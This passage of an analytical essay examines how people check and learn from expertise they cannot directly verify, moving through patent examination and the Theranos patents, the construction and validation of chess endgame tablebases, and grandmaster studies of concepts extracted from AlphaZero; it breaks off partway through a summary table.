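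Mark Lemley, a patent scholar, has argued that the patent office is right not to learn much about each application, because few patents ever matter. Seymore cites Lemley's finding that 95% of patents are never used. On this view, courts should closely examine the few that people fight over. Frakes and Wasserman later concluded that longer examination would save more than it cost. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm invalid patents do outside court, for example when a small company pays for a licence because it cannot afford a lawsuit.

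### Experiments that examiners take on trust

Longer searches would do little to show whether inventions work, because that evidence usually comes from the applicant. Janet Freilich, a law professor, graded the experiments in 500 life-science patents and applications against a scientific journal's reporting standard. Such standards cover, for instance, how many animals or patients took part and whether researchers assigned the treatments at random. Most of the experiments scored very badly. Freilich concluded that other scientists would probably fail to repeat them at least as often as they fail to repeat published experiments.

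These grades measure how carefully people designed and described their experiments. Freilich did not repeat the experiments, and a drug can work even if the first study of it was sloppy. Lawyers who draft patents also have little reason to mention randomisation, since examiners rarely ask about it. Freilich suggests that most patented inventions probably do not work, but the grades cannot establish that. The grades are better evidence that an examiner reading these applications would have struggled to tell which inventions work.

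*Patent Reality Checks*, written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by the law professor Jorge Contreras (2021), cites another of Freilich's findings, that 17% of the experiments in recent US chemistry and biology patents never took place. Applicants may lawfully include these "prophetic examples" to describe results they hope for. Such an example can help them protect a use of the invention that turns out not to work.

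Contreras sorts patents on inventions that do not work into fakes, fictions and mistakes. The inventor of a fake knows it does not work. Fictions come from people who sincerely believe in ideas such as cold fusion or a warp drive, and mistakes come from researchers who file before they have confirmed a promising result. Examiners can often spot a warp drive by reading the application, but a competent fraud is much harder to catch because the applicant is trying to deceive them and can write whatever a skilled reader would find plausible.

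Examiners may let a patent through even when they know about a fraud in the research behind it. Hwang Woo Suk's research team in South Korea claimed to have produced stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and investigators found that he had falsified key data. The US examiner of his patent application cited a news article about the fraud, but suggested that a sworn declaration about the data might overcome the objection. Hwang supplied one, and the office granted the patent in 2014. Contreras also cites work by Freilich and Soomi Kim, who found that retracting a scientific paper had little or no effect on whether the patent office granted a patent on the same research.

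### What the Theranos patents promised

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. The company raised hundreds of millions of dollars, but the journalist John Carreyrou reported in 2015 that its technology did not work as advertised, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors. Theranos had originally owned more than a thousand patents. On 9 March 2020 Labrador Diagnostics, which made its money by enforcing patents, sued the device maker BioFire over two of them. BioFire was about to release a test for COVID-19. After a public outcry, Labrador's parent company ended the lawsuit and offered free licences to anyone testing for the disease.

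Contreras asks how the patent office could have granted patents on technology that was incomplete at best and fraudulent at worst. One answer is that the law does not require a tested product. An inventor may apply with a design on paper if the description would enable a skilled person to build it. Patent claims are also much narrower than the claims companies make in press releases. The two patents in the Labrador case covered features of devices that move tiny amounts of fluid. A cartridge with a new arrangement of channels can do what its patent describes even if nobody has managed to run an accurate blood test on it. The failure of Theranos's product does not by itself show that either patent was invalid.

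This is a good defence of the examiners, but it doesn't answer Contreras's complaint about the consequences. Labrador did not need a working blood test to sue a company that was about to sell one. A patent on something that does not work can also count as prior art against the person who later makes it work. Contreras imagines someone patenting the idea of a piloted aeroplane before the Wright brothers built theirs, and doubts that the brothers would then have flown at Kitty Hawk. He proposes requiring applicants for certain kinds of invention to certify that their description is enabling, giving the public more say during examination, and penalising fraud more heavily.

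Anyone who took the Theranos patents as evidence that the machines worked was also mistaken. The patents showed only that examiners had found no legal reason to refuse the claims.

### Checks after the patent issues

After the US patent office grants a patent, anyone except the owner can use a procedure called inter partes review to ask a board at the office to cancel claims that were not new or were obvious. The challenger can rely only on earlier patents and printed publications, so this procedure cannot remove a patent simply because the invention does not work. Post-grant review does cover usefulness and enablement, but the challenger must apply within nine months of the grant. The EPO also allows nine months for objections, including that the description is inadequate.

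A company that is sued can raise all these grounds in court. But courts presume that an issued patent is valid, and the challenger needs clear and convincing evidence to overcome that. The examiner hears only from the applicant, while the court also hears from an opponent who has a financial reason to look for flaws and can demand the owner's internal documents.

Markets also do some checking, but of products rather than patents. If a product fails, customers stop buying it, yet its patent can stay in force and end up with a company like Labrador.

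The share of challenged patents that lose depends on which patents people choose to fight over, so it is a poor way to judge examiners' work, though people often use it. Suppose examiners have granted 100,000 patents, of which 10,000 are invalid. Competitors challenge 500 that look both weak and expensive to leave alone. The parties settle 200 of these disputes, and the board cancels 210 of the remaining 300 patents. That is 70%, although only 10% of all the granted patents were invalid. The result could also be 70% if 3% or 40% of them were invalid. To estimate the overall error rate, somebody would have to re-examine a random sample of granted patents, with much more time than the original examiners had.

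The figure also depends on the rules for accepting challenges, which people are still arguing over in the United States. *Senate IP Subcommittee Focuses on Fee-Setting, PTAB Rule in USPTO Oversight Hearing* (McDermott, 2026) reports that a rule for the board that hears these cases was a main topic when the USPTO's director, John Squires, appeared before senators in September 2026. If the office accepted only the strongest challenges, the share of patents that lost would rise even if the patents themselves stayed the same.

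### Inventions and applications that AI helps to write

Patent offices now have to decide who invented something when an AI system did much of the work. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which replaced guidance from 2024, treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and says that only a person can be an inventor. That person must have "conceived" the invention, which means having an idea of it so definite and complete that only ordinary skill was needed to carry it out. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) say that the law has not changed, but that the office is steering examiners towards a more flexible reading that favours granting patents.

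It is unclear how this would apply to NASA's antenna. The engineers chose the requirements and the search method, but they did not know the final shape until the program produced it, after which they could describe every bend. The guidance allows an AI system to "generate ideas" while a person conceives the invention, but it does not make clear whether recognising a finished design counts as conceiving it. The question may seldom come up in practice, because the office presumes that the named inventors are the real ones.

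European law reaches a similar result in a different way. In the EPO's *T 0528/25 (Designation of inventor/DABUS) of 05.02.2026* (2026), an appeal board considered a food container that Stephen Thaler credited to an AI system called DABUS. Thaler had entered his own name on the form but attached a statement about the machine's role. The board dismissed his appeal because he had not clearly named a person as the inventor. He later named himself without qualification, but too late, according to CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent Office*. The board also said that people can patent inventions developed with AI. According to Just Patent Law's *T 0528/25* (2026), which quotes the decision, the board reasoned that using an AI system always takes some human input, so a person who contributed to the invention can in principle be identified.

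These rules determine who may own the invention, but not whether it works. The EPO's guidance on descriptions is more relevant to that question. If an invention depends on a trained AI model, the applicant may have to disclose enough about the mathematical methods and training data for a skilled person to reproduce the result.

AI also makes applications quicker to write, which could add to examiners' load because they have to read every application, however little work went into writing it. *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that AI agents were generating inventions faster than patent offices could define who owned them. A contributor to *Will the “Human in the Loop” please stand up*, a 2026 conference report, warned about the "one-click" culture that some commercial drafting tools promote.

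American examiners are already short of time. The GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a report that Congress's auditors published in November 2026, found that the backlog of unexamined applications fell from about 838,000 in January 2025 to 756,000 in August 2026. These totals do not separate applications written with AI from the rest, so they don't measure how much work those applications add. The office reduced the backlog by requiring examiners to review more applications, cutting training and expanding the use of AI search tools, but applicants waited 11% longer for a final decision than in January 2025. In fiscal year 2025, 7.6% of examiners left, up from 2.9% in 2020. Current and former staff told the auditors that heavier workloads and less training could lower the quality of examination, which fits what Frakes and Wasserman found when examiners had fewer hours.

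Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, predicts that AI agents could shorten the review process to one year (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). The EPO has its own AI search tool, PreSearch, and epi Information's *Searching for prior art in the age of AI* describes an arrangement in which people remain responsible for final decisions.

Better search tools should help examiners find earlier documents, and so judge whether an invention is new and whether it is obvious. They will help less if applicants use similar tools to reword their claims until the software finds nothing close. Under the USPTO's rules, the examiner would then have to grant the patent or use other evidence to explain why the invention was obvious or not new.

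## Chess endgame databases that play perfectly without explaining why

An endgame database is a table that gives the result with perfect play for every position with a given set of chess pieces, and usually the number of moves a win takes. This coverage is complete, unlike a patent examiner's search, which can include only some of the earlier documents that might matter. Thomas Ströhlein described such a table in his 1970 doctoral thesis, and Ken Thompson of Bell Labs later computed many of the best-known ones.

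### Working backwards from checkmate

A program that builds a table first lists every arrangement of the pieces twice, once with White to move and once with Black to move. It marks the positions where Black is checkmated, then works backwards using two rules. If White can move to a position already marked as lost for Black, White wins. If every legal move by Black leads to a position already marked as won for White, Black loses.

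Suppose White has a king on f7 and a rook on h1, and Black's king is on h7. Black is in check and cannot escape, so this is checkmate. If the rook is on a1 instead and it is White's turn, White wins by moving it to h1. Now put Black's king on h8, leave the rook on a1, and let Black move. White's king guards two of the three squares next to the black king, so Black has to move to h7, which leads to the position White just won. The program therefore marks this position as lost for Black too.

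The program repeats these steps until it finds no new wins, and does the same for Black if Black has enough pieces to win. The remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to endings with fewer pieces, so the program needs the tables for those endings first. It calculates the length of a win by assuming that the winner takes the quickest route and the loser delays defeat as long as possible.

The program deduces each entry from the rules of chess and the entries it has already solved. If it applies the rules correctly, the whole table is right, and nobody has to estimate a failure rate from a sample.

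An endgame table's results depend on which rules the programmer included. In tournaments, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Thompson's table for two bishops against a knight leaves out this rule, and its longest wins take 66 moves. Some positions listed as certain wins can therefore end as draws in a tournament, although chess authorities have sometimes allowed extra moves for particular endings.

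### Checking the table itself

Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, used Thompson's tables to study how people learn from machines. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) wrote that the only known way to validate such a table was to compare it with another built from scratch. They set out to do this for the ending of queen against two bishops.

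The two kings have 462 possible placements if rotations and reflections count as the same position. One bishop can stand on any of 32 light squares, the other on any of 32 dark squares, and the queen on any of 64. This makes 462 × 32 × 32 × 64, or about 30 million positions, for each side to move. At one byte per position, the table would need about 58 megabytes, a trivial amount now but enough that the group had to buy a new disk.

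Thompson's tapes were also incompatible with the institute's machines, and loading them took months. The group then moved its chess software to a new computer and found discrepancies. The two machines stored the bytes of a number in different orders, and the original programmer had used some non-standard code. Debugging took another five months, and in December 1988 the second table was still only a plan. Even a correct table can give wrong answers if the program that reads it is faulty, so people have to check the program too.

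A separate program can also check a finished table without rebuilding it, by comparing each entry with those one move away. If White supposedly wins in ten moves, at least one move must lead to a position that Black loses in nine, and none may lead to a faster win. If every entry passes such tests, the table is correct, by the same argument that justifies building it backwards. This takes much less work than building the table again. But the checking program also has to apply the rules of chess correctly, and if its programmer misunderstood a rule in the same way as the table's programmer, the check won't catch the resulting errors.

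Comparing rival results has exposed errors. Claims of 67-move wins with two bishops against a knight, one move longer than Thompson's maximum, proved faulty. Haworth and Velliste (1998), in *Chess Endgames and Neural Networks*, compared published counts for king and pawn against king. With White to move, Clarke's 1977 table had 62,479 wins, while two later tables had 62,480. With Black to move, some tables had 97,992 positions and others 84,012. This difference of 13,980 was harmless because it is exactly the number of positions in which the pawn has already reached the last row, which some programmers included and others did not.

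*Data Assurance in Opaque Computations*, by Hurd and Haworth, surveys errors made in producing and publishing endgame data. Later tables by Eugene Nalimov and Christoph Wirth gave the same number of mutual zugzwangs, positions where either side would be worse off if it had to move, for every ending with up to five pieces. Hurd cites this agreement as the best evidence that such tables were correct before he formally proved that tables for four-piece endings without pawns follow from the laws of chess.

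Researchers still build a second set of tables when they need an independent check. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) computes its own tables from scratch for two chess endings and tests neural networks against them, so that the tables and the networks share no code or data.

### Knowing that a position is won

At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Thompson's table for queen against rook defended the rook's side against Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion. Masters could ordinarily win this ending against any human opponent. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* quotes Michie's account, which says that Berliner and Day failed despite many attempts. They asked what ideas lay behind the defence, but the table's roughly four million entries contained no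 explanations, and neither Thompson nor his program could tell them.

John Roycroft, a British endgame specialist who edited the magazine *EG*, was better prepared to learn from a table. He had played perfectly in an earlier test with rook against knight. He then turned to two bishops against a knight. Chess books had treated this ending as generally drawn until Thompson, at Roycroft's suggestion, computed its table of some 250 million positions.

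The old verdict rested partly on a defence that Kling and Horwitz published in 1851, in which Black puts the knight diagonally next to a corner, with the king beside it. The table showed that White can break this formation. In 1983 Roycroft described one of the longest wins in five phases. White first frees a trapped king or bishop, which can take a dozen moves, and then drives Black from the centre into the Kling and Horwitz formation in about 14 more. Breaking the formation takes about eight moves. The fourth phase takes more than 20 and showed at times "excruciating slowness and mystery". Roycroft could find it in no textbook. Black loses the knight in the fifth phase, which takes about a dozen moves.

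Roycroft's paper *Expert Against Oracle*, which Michie and Hayes-Michie attached to their report, describes a two-stage experiment. In October 1984 he set out to study the ending with any help he liked, except that all he could use from the table was 12 lines of play that people had already extracted. After months of private study, he played ten test positions against the table and won eight.

His efficiency in the games he won was 38%, which means that perfect play would have needed only 38 moves for every 100 he made. At that rate, any win that needs more than about 19 moves with perfect play would take him more than 50, so opponents in a tournament could often have claimed a draw. But this measure is harsh, because a player with a slow, reliable method has still learned how to win. Ten positions are also a small sample. Even if they were drawn at random, eight wins would be consistent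 with a true success rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%.

Roycroft, one of the most knowledgeable people in the field, had unlimited access to the table in the second stage. He could look up all the best moves and the number of moves left for any legal position. Michie and Hayes-Michie later concluded that he had still been unable to master the whole five-piece ending but had achieved "at least partial mastery".

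### A 71-move win sent to thirteen experts

The group next tried the ending of a queen against two bishops, which it expected to be even harder. Roycroft wrote to 13 players and analysts, enclosing one of the longest wins, which takes 71 moves with perfect play by both sides. He asked them to describe its main features in their own words and, if they wished, to suggest principles and name recurring patterns. Michie and Hayes-Michie describe all 13 as grandmasters, but in their list only Pal Benko, John Nunn, Jonathan Speelman and Jan Timman have that title.

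Only three people replied, and all wanted to remain anonymous. The first saw no special phases in the play. The second divided it into four phases, with breaks after moves 5, 24 and 60, and the third into three, with breaks after moves 10 and 43. They also disagreed about White's king. The first thought that it did little and that the queen drove Black's pieces to the edge almost alone. The second gave a whole phase to the king's march to the centre, and argued that the king had to advance because White could not win unless the queen helped it. The third compared White's play to a shepherd and a dog penning sheep, with the queen as the dog.

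The second reply was the most careful. Its writer recognised every manoeuvre he described, such as pinning a bishop or attacking from a new side, but could not see how a player would find them in the right order. He suspected that the order followed no pattern, and that people might invent the phases to make the play easier to follow.

The ten who didn't answer may have been awed by the complexity, as Michie and Hayes-Michie thought, or they may have been busy. The three replies are better evidence of difficulty, although they concern only one line of play, and the second writer said that more examples would help. Perfect play may also be a poor way to teach an ending, because a table gives the shortest win even if a slightly longer one would be much easier to understand.

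### Books, preparation and teaching rules

People have learned a lot from other tables. Nunn, one of the grandmasters on Roycroft's list, used Thompson's tables to analyse more than twenty endings in three books published between 1992 and 1995. Haworth and Velliste regard the books as a prime example of what such work can achieve, from correcting published analysis to making the theory of an ending easier to use.

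Two other grandmasters on the list, Timman and Speelman, adjourned a game at the Linares tournament in 1992 that could lead to the ending of two bishops against a knight. *A Database as a Second* describes how Timman prepared from published computer analysis and then won. His task was much easier than beating a perfect defender from any starting position, because he had a particular position to study, time to study it, and a human opponent.

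In *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (2010), Guid, Možina, Sadikov and Bratko tried to turn an endgame table into rules for teaching people. They worked on checkmate with a bishop and knight against a lone king, which many players find difficult. Against good defence, White has to force the lone king into a corner of the bishop's colour. A learning program proposed rules that fitted examples from the table. When a rule gave a wrong answer, a chess expert explained the mistake in ordinary chess terms, and the program used the explanation to form a better rule.

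The result was an ordered list of goals, such as delivering mate or driving the king towards the right corner. A player looks a few moves ahead and pursues the highest-ranked goal within reach. Chess teachers who reviewed the instructions judged them suitable for teaching. Their judgment is good evidence that the rules make sense to people who know the ending, but testing pupils before and after lessons would show more directly whether the rules help people win.

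### Michie's human window

A shorter description of a table is not necessarily easier to understand. *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Michie, 1985) describes a program that Ross Quinlan produced to recognise whether, in rook against knight, the side with the knight would lose within three half-moves (single moves by one player). A learning algorithm took 34 seconds to build a decision tree with 84 tests from 715 example positions, each described by 49 features that Quinlan had chosen. The tree was accurate and ran five times as fast as the best program Quinlan could write by hand, but a chess master who looked at it could make no sense of any of it.

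Michie argued that people can use machine knowledge properly only if it falls within a "human window", where it is both intelligible, so that they can see why it works, and executable, so that they can apply it in their heads. The rules of chess are intelligible, but choosing a move from them alone can mean following a tree of possible moves far too deep for human memory. A complete table is executable, because anyone could look up a move in it as in a telephone directory, but it is not intelligible, because it gives no reason for the move. Van Emden and Vellino argue that the window for queen against rook lies between these extremes, in descriptions that group positions into recognisable types and give each type a goal.

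They illustrate the danger of working outside the window with a Dutch steel company, Hoogovens. In the 1970s it automated a mill in which hot steel passed through a series of rollers, each running faster than the one before. A wrong speed could bring the line to a very expensive halt, so operators stayed on to override the computer if it went wrong. The operators could not follow what the computer was doing and were tempted to intervene when it was working well. Once they had learned to leave it alone, they also failed to act when it needed correcting.

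A chess player using a validated table is much better off than the mill operators. Programmers can check the table for every position before anyone relies on it, so nobody needs to supervise its moves. Conditions could arise at the mill that its designers had not tested, and the operators had to recognise a fault as it happened. Michie accepted that people can tolerate an unexplained program in some applications, but he thought it dangerous in nuclear power stations and missile warning systems.

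The window may be narrow or absent for some problems, but Michie also gives an encouraging example. A program learned readable rules for diagnosing 19 diseases of soya beans, and they were right in more than 99% of 376 new cases. A specialist's rules were initially 83% accurate, and he improved them to 93% before adopting the program's rules as his reference. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) proposes a more exact version of the window, which requires that people not have to search through too many possible rules or hold too much in working memory. According to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), people can learn only some of the rules of even a simple two-player game when the rules need long descriptions.

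### Using a verdict without an explanation

People can use a reliable verdict in many ways without being able to explain it. An editor can correct a book that lists a won position as a draw, and a composer of chess problems can check whether a solution works. A player with an endgame database open can make perfect moves without understanding any of them. Programs can use these verdicts too; according to *Learning to Play* (2026), the draughts program Chinook, which became man–machine world champion in 1994, got much of its strength from databases that covered every position with up to eight pieces.

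The verdict can help even when a player cannot consult the table. The second writer who answered Roycroft thought the most important thing players had learned from the computer was that a queen normally beats two bishops. The main exception he knew was a drawn position that Italian analysts had studied in the 1760s. A player who would once have agreed to a draw now has a reason to play on, and may win if the opponent defends badly.

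Players at the board still have to find the moves themselves, and the table's result applies only to the exact set of pieces it covers. A player who knows only that two bishops beat a knight cannot tell whether they still win if Black also has a pawn, but knowing how the bishops win would at least let the player work out whether the pawn interferes.

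## What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves

Endgame tables give exact results, but only for positions with a few pieces. For other positions, players rely on chess engines, whose evaluations are estimates. Engines overtook the best human players in the late 1990s, so even grandmasters using them have to judge moves they might never have found.

### How an engine evaluates a position

Stockfish, the strongest engine, looks ahead through possible moves and replies and scores the positions where it stops in centipawns, nominally hundredths of a pawn. A move's score is the score after the opponent's best reply. If Black can answer a White move in three ways, leading to scores of +80, +30 and −40 for White, the move scores −40.

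AlphaZero, an engine that the company DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, uses a neural network with two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each legal move, and the value estimates the result of the game. A search then explores possible lines of play. At each position it follows the move with the highest total of

average value so far + c × policy × √N / (1 + n)

where N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried that move, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1.5 and N is 100. An obvious move with a policy of 0.6, an average value of 0.10 and 80 tries gets 0.21. A strange move with a policy of 0.05, an average value of 0.15 and only two tries gets 0.40, so the search tries it next. If its value holds up, it collects more visits, and AlphaZero normally plays the most-visited move.

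A player cannot easily check an engine's move by reasoning, because a good move has to work against every reply. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) notes that theorists believe evaluating game trees in general lies outside NP, so there is probably no short proof that a player could check. Players therefore try the reply that worries them, see how the engine answers, and continue until the advantage becomes something they recognise, such as an extra piece. They can also let the engine play both sides many times and count the results. Either method can expose a bad move, but both depend on the engine's play, so players may miss a flaw in how it evaluates positions.

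### Finding a concept in the network

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract general ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to people. Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a position into a list of numbers called activations. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. To measure how strongly the concept was present in a position, they multiplied each activation by its weight and added the results.

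Earlier work gave them reason to expect this to find something. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many close matches between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's activations, even though AlphaZero was trained without human games.

To find new concepts, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a line that it rated clearly lower. They looked for the weights v with the smallest total size that satisfied

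v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines. The inequality needs a small margin, because otherwise weights of zero would satisfy it. For example, suppose there are only two activations, the preferred line exceeds the rejected one by 2 on the first and falls short by 1 on the second, and the margin is 1. The smallest solution is a weight of 0.5 on the first and 0 on the second. Minimising total size favours solutions like this with few non-zero weights. The problem is convex, which means that any solution that cannot be improved by small changes is the best one overall.

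The researchers added further constraints from rejected lines that branched off later. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They took their starting positions from games in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 rating points, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the other.

Most of the resulting directions were useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. They first tested whether they could teach each concept to a student network, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.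 This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter tested novelty. The researchers reconstructed each concept from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

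The teaching test is good evidence that a concept is useful to a network. The novelty test is weaker evidence that people don't know the concept, because a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely appears in grandmasters' games. The novelty test also measures both sets of games through AlphaZero's own activations. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) read human concepts from the early layers of a different chess network with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers may contain unfamiliar ideas or store familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

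### Five minutes with each solution

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names the four grandmasters who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All have held world championship titles. Kramnik had co-authored the 2022 study of AlphaZero's concepts.

Each player received puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first chose moves without help and explained their thinking. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but no description of the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They worked at home, with two hours for the first stage, one for the second and two for the third. A player with 12 puzzles therefore had about ten minutes per puzzle and five minutes to study each solution.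 The researchers counted a correct move as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong.

The published scores do not identify the players.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

One of the first-stage puzzles came from the ninth move of a game. The grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead, inviting Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3 anyway. The only difference is that the black pawn has moved one square, which weakens the shelter of Black's king. In one continuation, this lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game, a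 sacrifice that would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn near White's own king. Schut and colleagues say the plans improve White's pieces and exploit the opponent's weaknesses, but they concede it may not be clear exactly what the two have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept scored zero out of four before studying it and two out of four afterward.

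*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the free chess site Lichess, questions whether such gains show that the players learned the concepts. Its author argues that strong players often know an idea and notice that it might apply, but reject it because they miss one critical move later. The bishop puzzle supports this, because grandmasters know about provoking pawn weaknesses and the hard part is seeing that the queen sacrifice works.

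### How strong the evidence is

All four players improved, but this would happen one time in sixteen even if each had been equally likely to improve or get worse. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because it would be about 0.32 even if the changes varied as little as these counts allow. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors, rather than seven. This would still be fairly good evidence if the 13 concepts were independent, but each player worked on several of them.

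A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group, whereas the student networks were compared with networks trained on random positions. After seeing a dozen solutions in which the natural move was often wrong, a player might look harder for strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this, but reply that top players already search for such ideas routinely. This reply is weak because even top players have to decide how much time to spend on unlikely moves, and they could see from the solutions that looking for them helped in these puzzles. A second group could have studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the tested concepts. If its scores had risen as much, the concepts would not explain the gain.

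The researchers also counted only AlphaZero's move as correct, so a player who found an equally good alternative would get no credit. They checked AlphaZero's evaluations by having it play against itself, but any error in how it assesses positions could affect both the evaluations and the games. Stockfish searches differently, so it would provide a more independent check.

What AlphaZero was trained to do may also differ from what a player is trying to do. In the 2023 version of the paper, one grandmaster said that a move leading to a draw was the wrong choice in practice. Schut and colleagues note that human players can exploit an opponent's limited skill, time or energy, whereas AlphaZero learned to play as well as possible against itself. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept, and these scores don't support a much stronger claim.

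### Positions that are level only for engines

An engine can evaluate a position correctly even when its evaluation is a poor guide to how people will do. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) examines 1,661 opening positions that are common on Lichess and that Stockfish scores within 10 centipawns of zero. It compares White's results in each position with what the players' ratings predicted. If White is predicted to score 51.5% but scores 56.5%, the position has a skew of five percentage points.

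Some skew would appear by chance, so Park randomly split the players' accounts into two groups and measured each position's skew separately in games played within each group. Among positions from the same opening family, an extra point of skew in one group went with an extra 0.69 points in the other. Chance alone would give a figure near zero. When Park compared the original month with games played eight months later, the figure was 0.90.

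The typical skew was only about two points, but in 71 positions it reached at least five points, about the effect of a 50-point rating advantage, in the same direction in both groups. These included both sharp gambits and quiet positions. Players on the side that did worse spent about two-thirds longer on their move than players on the favoured side.

Small errors in Stockfish's evaluations are unlikely to explain this. A deeper search put 267 of the positions outside the 10-centipawn limit, but removing them barely changed the result. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design, also rated all but one of the positions as roughly level, although by a looser standard.

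Park did not establish that the positions themselves cause the skew. Players who enter a particular line may have prepared it at home, which would also explain why the favoured side moves faster. About three-quarters of the data came from blitz, a fast form of chess, so the skews may differ in long tournament games. But a player choosing an opening cannot assume that a score of zero means equal practical chances. In *From Engine-Optimal To Human-Optimal*, Elbert, Landeck and Flath (2026) use millions of such recurring positions to train a system that recommends moves that work well for people, even where an engine ranks other moves higher.

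### Weaker moves that help a partner

People who copy an engine's move often cannot follow it up. Hamade and colleagues tested whether an engine could avoid this problem by choosing moves that suit a weaker partner. In their main experiment, two teams each had a strong engine and a weak one, and before each of a team's moves, a coin toss decided which of its two engines would play. The partners could not consult each other.

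The weak partner was Maia, a network trained to predict human players' moves. This version imitated players rated about 1100, around the 20th percentile on Lichess. One team paired Maia with Leela. The other paired it with an engine that looked two moves ahead (one by each side), modelled what every player might do, and chose the move with the highest average chance of winning across the possible coin tosses.

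This engine's team scored 66.5% against Leela's team, although the engine scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Its own moves gave up an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its Maia partner gave up 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner gave up 4.21. The engine's team therefore lost 0.21 points per move through the engine's weaker play and gained 0.84 through its partner's smaller losses.

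Part of that difference came from traps that the engine set for Leela's partner. The experimenters also tried hand-and-brain chess, in which the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak partner chooses a move with it. The most successful engine in this format scored about 60%, even though the pieces it named made its partner's moves slightly worse on average than the moves Maia chose unaided. It seems to have won by causing the other team to make errors, so beating Leela's team does not by itself show that an engine's moves are easy to follow.

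The results carried over only partly to other partners. When paired with models of 23 individual Lichess players, the coin-toss engine had a median score of 53.3% and a clear advantage with 18 of the models. An engine trained alongside Maia lost when its partner was a weakened version of Stockfish, similar to Maia in strength but different in style.

Hamade and colleagues did not test any people. In *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, Yang paired eight club players with a version of Maia rated 1500. The players generally trusted it little, and many felt that it was following a different plan from theirs. Some still took its unexpected moves as signs of superior insight, although it played only at the level of an intermediate club player.

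### What players gain and lose by training with engines

Engine help can improve chess players' results, but how much they learn depends on when they get it. Poulidis's *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a 12-week experiment with more than 200 chess-club students. Everyone received automatic tips from an AI system while playing and solving puzzles, and one group could also ask for the solution at any time. Knowledge at Wharton reports that players who received only the automatic tips improved by 64%, while those who could also ask for solutions improved by 30%.

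According to INSEAD Knowledge, the players who could ask for solutions knew they were relying on the AI too much but used it more over time. A likely reason for their smaller gains is that they skipped the effort of finding moves themselves. Both groups improved and both had AI help, so the comparison does not show that training with an engine is worse than training without one. Glessmer (2026) notes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that about half of the participants were 18 or younger. Experienced players may be better at deciding when to ask.

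Outside an experiment, players also choose whether to analyse their games. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) studies this choice using about a million Lichess games between people and bots. Keener or stronger players may ask for analysis more often, so even if players who use engines improve more than those who don't, some of that improvement might have happened anyway.

### Accepting, using and understanding

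A player can accept a move because an engine recommends it, get good results with it, or understand why it works. The studies provide different amounts of evidence for each.

| Study | Accepting | Using well | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schut and colleagues, grandmasters | Not tested separately | Some evidence: they found more of AlphaZero's moves in new positions | Individual plans, judging by their comments; not shown for the concepts |
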